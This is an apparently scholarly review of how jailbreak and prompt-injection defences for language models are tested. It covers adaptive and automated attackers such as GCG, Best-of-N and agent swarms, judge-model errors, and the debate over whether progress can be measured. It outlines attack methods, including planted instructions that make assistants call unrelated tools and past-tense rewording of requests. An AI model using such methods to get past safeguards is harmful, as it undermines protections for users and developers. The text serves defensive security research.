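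The detectors resisted attacks a little better but interfered more with ordinary use. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the users' tasks with no defence and 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. The researchers still thought detectors were worth having as one layer among several, since they stop careless attackers.

### Worse than a decade earlier?

Nasr and colleagues claim that in this respect the testing of chat-model defences is "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. They say many papers use only a fixed set of jailbreaks or injections that worked on older models, while others run a general algorithm such as GCG with little computation and without adapting it to the defence.

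They cite examples of both habits but do not count them, and the image record makes the comparison doubtful. According to Tramèr and colleagues, researchers tried adaptive attacks on almost none of the image defences they proposed in 2017, so chat-model researchers could hardly have done worse. Some chat-model teams did try adaptive attacks, including the SmoothLLM and perplexity filter teams. The claim is easier to defend if it is about how misleading a careless test can be. In 2017, someone who ran projected gradient descent at its default settings had a strong attack on any network with usable gradients. GCG's results at default settings vary so much from model to model that a low success rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

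The researchers trace the lapse to a difference between the two kinds of attack. An expert who tests an image defence adapts a short program to it, and the program carries out the attack. Automated text attacks are slow and need a lot of tuning, and people who write prompts by hand and revise them after reading the replies often do better. A strong test of a text defence therefore needs skilled people, who are expensive to hire in large numbers, so it is more convenient to use a list of old prompts.

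In their contest, participants collectively succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. But hundreds of people had tried some of these scenarios, and the search had one attempt at each. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So in late 2025 the search did about as well as a very committed individual, and a large group did better than either.

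Most submissions failed, even against undefended models. In the scenario that tested Protect AI's detector, the success rate against GPT-5 was 0.0%, with and without the detector. According to the paper, competitors beat every challenge, so their successes there must have been too rare to show up after rounding.

Nasr and colleagues advise researchers who design defences to spend time attacking them by hand and to release them in a form others can easily query. They also warn against treating their automated attacks as the new test to pass, as some image researchers treated AutoAttack.

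### Language models as the adaptive attacker

If adapting an attack takes an expert, a language model might be able to do the expert's work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this on image defences, where success is easy to check. The model received a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and had to write a program that altered the pictures within the usual bound. An attack counted as successful if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered pictures.

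The researchers wanted real research code, so they narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that definitely described a defence and had public code, chosen for variety. Most of that code still would not run after a few hours' work, but the rest gave them 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a Google self-study course on how to break them.

| Model | Simplified defences broken | Original code broken |
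|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 of 24 (75%) | 6 of 51 (reported as 13%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 of 24 (54%) | 11 of 51 (21%) |

The 13% is approximate, because six of 51 is nearer 12% and one caption in the paper gives 9 of 51 for the same model. The gap between the two columns is far larger than this discrepancy.

Carlini and his co-authors had split the task into the steps a human expert would take, which shows where the newer model got stuck. It turned 31 of the 51 defences into a function that takes a picture and returns scores, and it obtained a gradient for 22 of those. A single gradient step worked as an attack on 13, and repeated steps worked on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient to follow. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't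 have. Showing them the published attack on a defence hardly helped.

These results are for models from early 2025, and the capabilities of such systems have since changed a great deal. Still, the results suggest that a published attack algorithm is a small part of an adaptive test. The algorithm for attacking images had been public since 2017, and the models mostly failed at the engineering needed to apply it to somebody else's code.

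### Is the attacker too strong?

Eykholt and colleagues had complained in 2024 that researchers grant attackers unrealistic powers. Nasr and colleagues openly assume a powerful attacker, who has a large amount of computation and may know how the defence works. They explain that they wanted to find out whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. They accept that much real security depends on how much computation an attack needs, as with ciphers that no existing computer can crack. But they don't think a defence deserves the same credit if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day.

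Their own results weaken the objection further, because the search rarely needed all the queries it was allowed. When it succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations of model and defence, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Eykholt and colleagues had hoped that monitoring would catch an attacker who sends thousands of odd queries, but a few dozen would provide much less evidence of an attack.

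The more generous assumption is that the attacker gets feedback. The search received the assistant's replies and, when it attacked a detector, the detector's confidence score. Someone who hides instructions in a web page normally sees neither, because a stranger's assistant reads the page. They could practise on their own account if the stranger uses a commercial product, but not on a company's private system. The assumption is more realistic for jailbreaks, because the attacker is the user and reads every reply.

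### Defenders and attackers in 2026

People who build defences have accepted the criticism, at least in print. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on classifiers that read a model's internal activations, cites the finding that adaptive attacks can bypass most existing guardrails. Other developers have moved protection out of the model and into ordinary software that decides which actions an assistant may take. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these newer defences, like the earlier ones, are tested on a fixed benchmark of attacks. It re-tests one of them, Progent, with attacks adapted to the defence. Progent's inventors had already included their own adaptive analysis in an appendix, so adaptive testing had not disappeared.

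*APEX* (2026), which presents a defence that also guards an assistant's actions, shows how much testing still depends on the inventors' judgement. It reports that no adaptive attack succeeded on two benchmarks. The team also tried an automated attack called AutoDojo on a third, but left out the results because the attack did little better than the benchmark's original ones. The paper discloses this and adds that stronger strategies would be needed. Under the image-era rules, the team would have been expected to build such a strategy itself, since a weak attack can't show whether a defence is good.

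Attackers made more progress than defenders in automating their work. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker, driven by a language model, that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds while trying to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a filter in the application's code that checked each reply before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Finding a known secret in a reply is much easier than recognising harmful advice, so the result may not carry over to jailbreaks.

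*Claudini*, in which AI agents designed better search algorithms, proposes that any new defence should at least withstand that kind of attack. Such attacks would then play roughly the role for text that AutoAttack played for images, although the agents' algorithms need the model's weights.

Testing the newest models with old attacks reveals almost nothing. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) trains a model to jailbreak others over several messages, and it succeeds on an average of 82.6% of requests across five smaller or older models. Four models with more safety training, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, resisted every attack that involved no training. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed prompt injection attacks had stopped working by mid-2025 and that attacks written by people had nearly stopped working too.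 Fewer than 1% of the attacks reused from a public contest worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That figure doesn't show how well people would do if they set out to break the new models with new attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then built a stronger attacker. Sixteen agents in eight teams search in parallel, share notes on a common board and can look up the best attempts so far. Together they may query the target 320 times. In each of 100 scenarios, the planted text must make the assistant call an unrelated tool with exactly the right details. In one, it must make an assistant that is booking a chemistry lesson log a set of blood-pressure readings. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which the target resisted.

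| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, would have earned a perfect score against the weaker attacker alone. Against itself as the attacker, with the full budget, it failed in a third of the scenarios. Reporting the result at two budgets also partly answers the complaint about unlimited attackers, because readers can choose the budget that seems realistic.

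These rates overstate the danger to someone using a Gemini product. The researchers switched off Google's safety classifiers and the other protections outside the model, and they chose harmless goals so that a model would not refuse merely because an action looked malicious. In a smaller test on AgentDojo scenarios, with the protections on and a weaker attacker, the method succeeded in 6 of 80 cases within 25 queries.

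It is unclear whether programs have now overtaken people at attacking language models, as they did on images long ago. Kurakin and colleagues did not test human attackers on their 100 scenarios, and Nasr and colleagues' comparison of people and programs is a year older. Kurakin and colleagues also found that most teams that build automated attackers keep the code or the trained model private for fear of misuse. This hinders adaptive testing because nobody else can run those attackers when a new model comes out. The only open and reproducible one they could find, from Meta's research group, succeeded in 2 of the 80 scenarios.

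## The dispute over whether the new problems can be measured

In February 2025, eight months before they helped to break the twelve defences, Carlini and Tramèr published a position paper with Javier Rando and Jie Zhang of ETH Zürich. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* argued that language models raise difficulties that better testing alone would not remove. It claimed that the field now studies problems that are less clearly defined than those of the image era, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

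### A harsher title

Rando and colleagues presented the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning under a harsher title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They changed one phrase in the abstract, from the 2025 warning that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress" to a warning that it "may be failing" to do so. They kept the three claims, the discussion of jailbreaks and the replies to critics. The newest references still date from early 2025, so the new title doesn't rest on new evidence.

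The text is also milder than the title. Rando and his co-authors accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they say resistance to worst-case attacks has barely improved.

In the shorter version for a 2025 workshop, Rando and colleagues moved the case studies to an appendix. The main text mentions only three of the four opposing views. It omits the view that newer models are getting harder to attack, which the 2026 title contradicts most directly.

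### What the image bound had fixed

The 8/255 limit on pixel changes kept a picture's correct label fixed fairly well and gave every attack and defence the same conditions. A ban on harmful output sets no such limit on the input, because it applies whatever the user types.

Without a bound on how much an attacker can change the input, it is unclear what should count as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the model to repeat a harmful text the user supplied. The output is harmful, but we learn nothing new about the model from it. Randomized smoothing and adversarial training, which are used as defenses, both rely on a fixed bound, so they can't be transferred directly to a problem without one.

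Image researchers could also check an attack by removing the limit on how much it could change the image, because an attack that still fails must be faulty. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) points out that this check does not work on chat models, because even unlimited text attacks often fail unless people do a lot of manual work.

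The number of attempts can also act as a hidden budget. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a published comparison between GCG and Generation Exploitation, an attack that only varies the settings a model uses to pick its next token. The inventors of Generation Exploitation had reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. But GCG got one reply per request, while their own method drew 8 replies under each of 49 settings and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

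$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

so a large part of the gap could come from the extra tries.

Chouldechova and her co-authors sent 160 unmodified requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, 50 times each, at a high randomness setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model and requests, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a new jailbreak should have to beat simply repeating the request.

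### Requests that may not be harmful

The 83% also depends on what the 160 requests ask for. The compilers intended each one to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven was borderline, and answering two was clearly allowed. The compilers had reported a success rate above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a failure of OpenAI's ban.

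People mostly agree on whether an image shows a cat, though image benchmarks can also contain wrong labels. But Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work. They call using judge models circular because it leaves the definition of harm to the same kind of system that researchers are testing.

### How a judge's errors distort a comparison

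A judge model makes two kinds of error. It can miss harmful replies, and it can flag harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues write the success rate that researchers should expect to measure as

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Their example has two systems that are equally easy to attack. (The two error rates in the table follow from the other figures.)

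| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Harmful replies the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless replies the judge flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks clearly less safe, although the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Readers can't detect this problem if a benchmark reports only the judge's overall accuracy. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely report a judge's errors separately for each model.

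*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), on which Schwinn also worked, tested four judge models against human ratings. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. People then rated 6,642 replies on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, most of the judges' accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Combining the judges did not help much, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

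The title is too sweeping if it refers to all replies. To save labour, people rated only the replies that a further judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which a judge can easily recognise, so the near-chance accuracy applies to doubtful replies. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of these flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% for harmful and 22% for harmless, but it also says that the counts fall as the ratings rise, which is impossible if 78% were harmful.)

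Doubtful replies matter most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five attacks, makes random changes to the characters of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless replies. The researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

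An attack that uses a judge's scores in its search, as the REINFORCE version of GCG does, can also learn the judge's mistakes. When this version attacked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, one judge ranked harmful replies above harmless ones 48% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in a sample of replies to their own attack, but they used different judges and models.

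Rando and colleagues add that some defences filter replies with a model much like the benchmark's judge. A defence that used the judge itself and blocked everything it flagged would get a perfect score, even if the judge missed many harmful replies. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers can also manipulate judge models, and that a judge's resistance depends heavily on the model used and the wording of its instructions.

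Unannounced updates to closed models also make attacks harder to measure. Schwinn and colleagues say that outsiders still can't tell why the published GCG suffixes stopped working on some commercial models. If the judge is a closed model, an update to it can change an attack's measured success rate even when the attack stays the same.

### Four replies from the other side

Rando and his co-authors discuss four possible objections to their view. One is that the new problems are harder because, unlike the old ones, they are realistic and involve actual attackers. Researchers could have invented a toy problem for text, such as jailbreaks of a fixed length, but mostly chose not to.

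Schwinn and colleagues give good evidence for this view, although they argue for working on simpler problems. Rewriting a harmful request in the past tense, or asking politely, was enough to jailbreak most leading models of the time. People found these weaknesses, which automated attacks had missed, by working on the real problem.

Rando and colleagues reply that a paper revealing a dangerous weakness in a real product is useful even if nobody can quantify the harm, but a paper meant to advance scientific understanding needs a problem on which researchers can measure progress. They want authors to state which of these aims they have and reviewers to judge the paper accordingly. This answers the objection only in part, since it doesn't show that progress on a toy problem would carry over to the real one.

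Another objection is that forbidding an output may be easier than classifying correctly. An image classifier must answer "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat, so its developer can't block the answer altogether. But a developer who never wants a language model to give instructions for explosives can check every reply for them. Schwinn and colleagues note that image researchers did not have this option, because a wrong label looks no different from a right one. They also cite strong test results for classifiers that screen both prompts and replies.

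Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can appear in many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. They are equally sceptical of defences that look for harmful states inside the model, because attackers had got past similar detectors for images. Their caution was justified, since circuit breakers were among the twelve defences broken later that year. The objection they are answering is stronger when the forbidden output is known exactly, as it was for the filter that checked replies for a secret.

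Some people think that several imperfect safeguards together may be enough. A company can screen prompts and replies, watch for accounts that send odd requests, and keep the details private, so that an attacker has to get past all of these. Rando and colleagues agree that this has clearly protected users. But they object that outsiders can't test a system whose parts are secret, and they cite cases in other fields where shutting out independent researchers led to serious security failures.

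Their complaint shows that outsiders can't measure how safe such a system is, but it doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Kurakin and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, so they could attack Gemini models with Google's outer protections both on and off. An outside team would have seen only the combined result of the model and its protections.

### Are newer models harder to attack?

The fourth objection is that the field must be making progress because newer models resist attacks better than older ones. Rando and colleagues reply that this may be true of typical attacks, but a determined attacker can still get harmful answers from most models, and rare successes matter more as models become more capable. They add that nobody can be sure how much resistance has improved without reliable tests.

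*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* shows how much the measured success rate depends on the attack. All the models in the table had the same protective system prompt. The last two columns show the success rates of GCG and of random search with a handwritten template.

| Model | Chatbot Arena rating | GCG | Template with random search |
|---|---|---|---|
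| Llama 2 7B | 1037 | 36% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1152 | 9% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1171 | 10% | 97% |

Someone using only GCG would conclude that Meta had made its models much safer, while someone using only the other attack would conclude the opposite. All three models are small, open and from 2023 and 2024, so the table can't settle the question for 2026 systems.

Kurakin and colleagues' 2026 prompt-injection tests are better evidence for the objection, since newer Gemini models resisted the same attacker far more often than older ones. The tests also needed no judge of harm, because a program can check whether the assistant called the attacker's tool. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, is not part of the Flash line, so its advantage may not come only from being newer. The results also concern planted instructions rather than jailbreaks. They are still hard to reconcile with a title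 that denies any progress, but they fit the milder text better, since even Argon often failed against the strongest attacker.

### Smaller problems with checkable answers

Schwinn and colleagues published their position paper in the same month as Rando and colleagues. They largely agreed with Rando and colleagues' diagnosis but made more specific proposals. They think attacks on chat models are weak mainly because the search algorithms are weak, and they suggest several ways researchers can improve the algorithms without first agreeing on what harm is.

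- A benchmark could cover one narrow behaviour, such as using slurs when told to. Checking a reply for slurs is far easier than judging whether it is harmful.
- Benchmarks could report different harms separately. HarmBench counts the copying of protected text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it.
- Researchers could measure how far an attack raises the probability of a chosen reply, which requires no judge.
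- A developer could train a model to hide a key unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful input exists, so a failed search would be the attack's fault.

The hidden key uses the same idea as the puzzles of Carlini and colleagues and the planted adversarial examples of Zimmermann and colleagues. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies could build models with hidden keys, since academics don't know how commercial safeguards work. They also want companies to guarantee researchers access to unchanging versions of closed models for a set period.

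Precision alone does not make a test useful. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a benchmark that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could score it without error, but the scores would have nothing to do with safety. A slur benchmark is much closer to a real concern, but it may be a poor guide to whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

Later results support the claim that narrow problems make progress easier to measure, but they also suggest that the gains may not carry over. In *Claudini*, AI agents made clear gains on a narrow random-string task, but these did not amount to a major advance in jailbreaking. Geisler and colleagues' results on forced openings also suggest that building a good attack includes finding a good measure of harm, two problems that Schwinn and colleagues had hoped to treat separately.

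*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a compromise called ReliableBench, which uses real harmful requests but only the 41 on which judges agreed best with people. Even on these, the judges' average accuracy was 70%, up from 53% or 57% (the paper gives both figures). A request that is easy to judge is also not necessarily an important one.

Schwinn and colleagues also expected that few outsiders would re-test defences for chat models, because it takes so much computation and time. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences, but their team included staff from three leading AI companies.

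### What a bound for text might look like

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* proposes limiting how improbable an attacker's text may be. The researchers counted how often each token follows each other token in a trillion tokens of books, web pages, code and other text. For every stretch of eight tokens in a prompt, they compute

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_8) = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

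where P is the share of cases in which the second token of a pair followed the first. A prompt is allowed only if the value stays below 38,276 everywhere, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of ordinary text.

If six of the seven pairs in a stretch each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the result is about 7,200 and the stretch passes. With two one-in-a-billion pairs, the result is about 52,000 and the prompt fails. An attacker can therefore use an occasional strange combination but not a string of gibberish.

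This measure doesn't depend on the model under attack, so researchers can use the same limit for every model. It is also a table of counts, so unlike a perplexity filter based on a neural network, it has no network for an attacker to fool. The researchers also report how much computation each attack needs, counted in arithmetic operations.

The limit constrains some attacks much more than others. When random search was adapted to stay within it, the attack's success rate fell from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B, because it was already using more common token pairs there.

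The pixel bound also kept the right answer fixed, which this limit can't do. A harmful request in fluent English passes easily, and so does a made-up story that persuades the model to answer it. The limit makes comparisons between attacks fairer, but researchers still need a judge to decide which attacks succeeded. The paper observes that a judge that detected jailbreaks perfectly would solve the problem, since a developer could run it on every reply.
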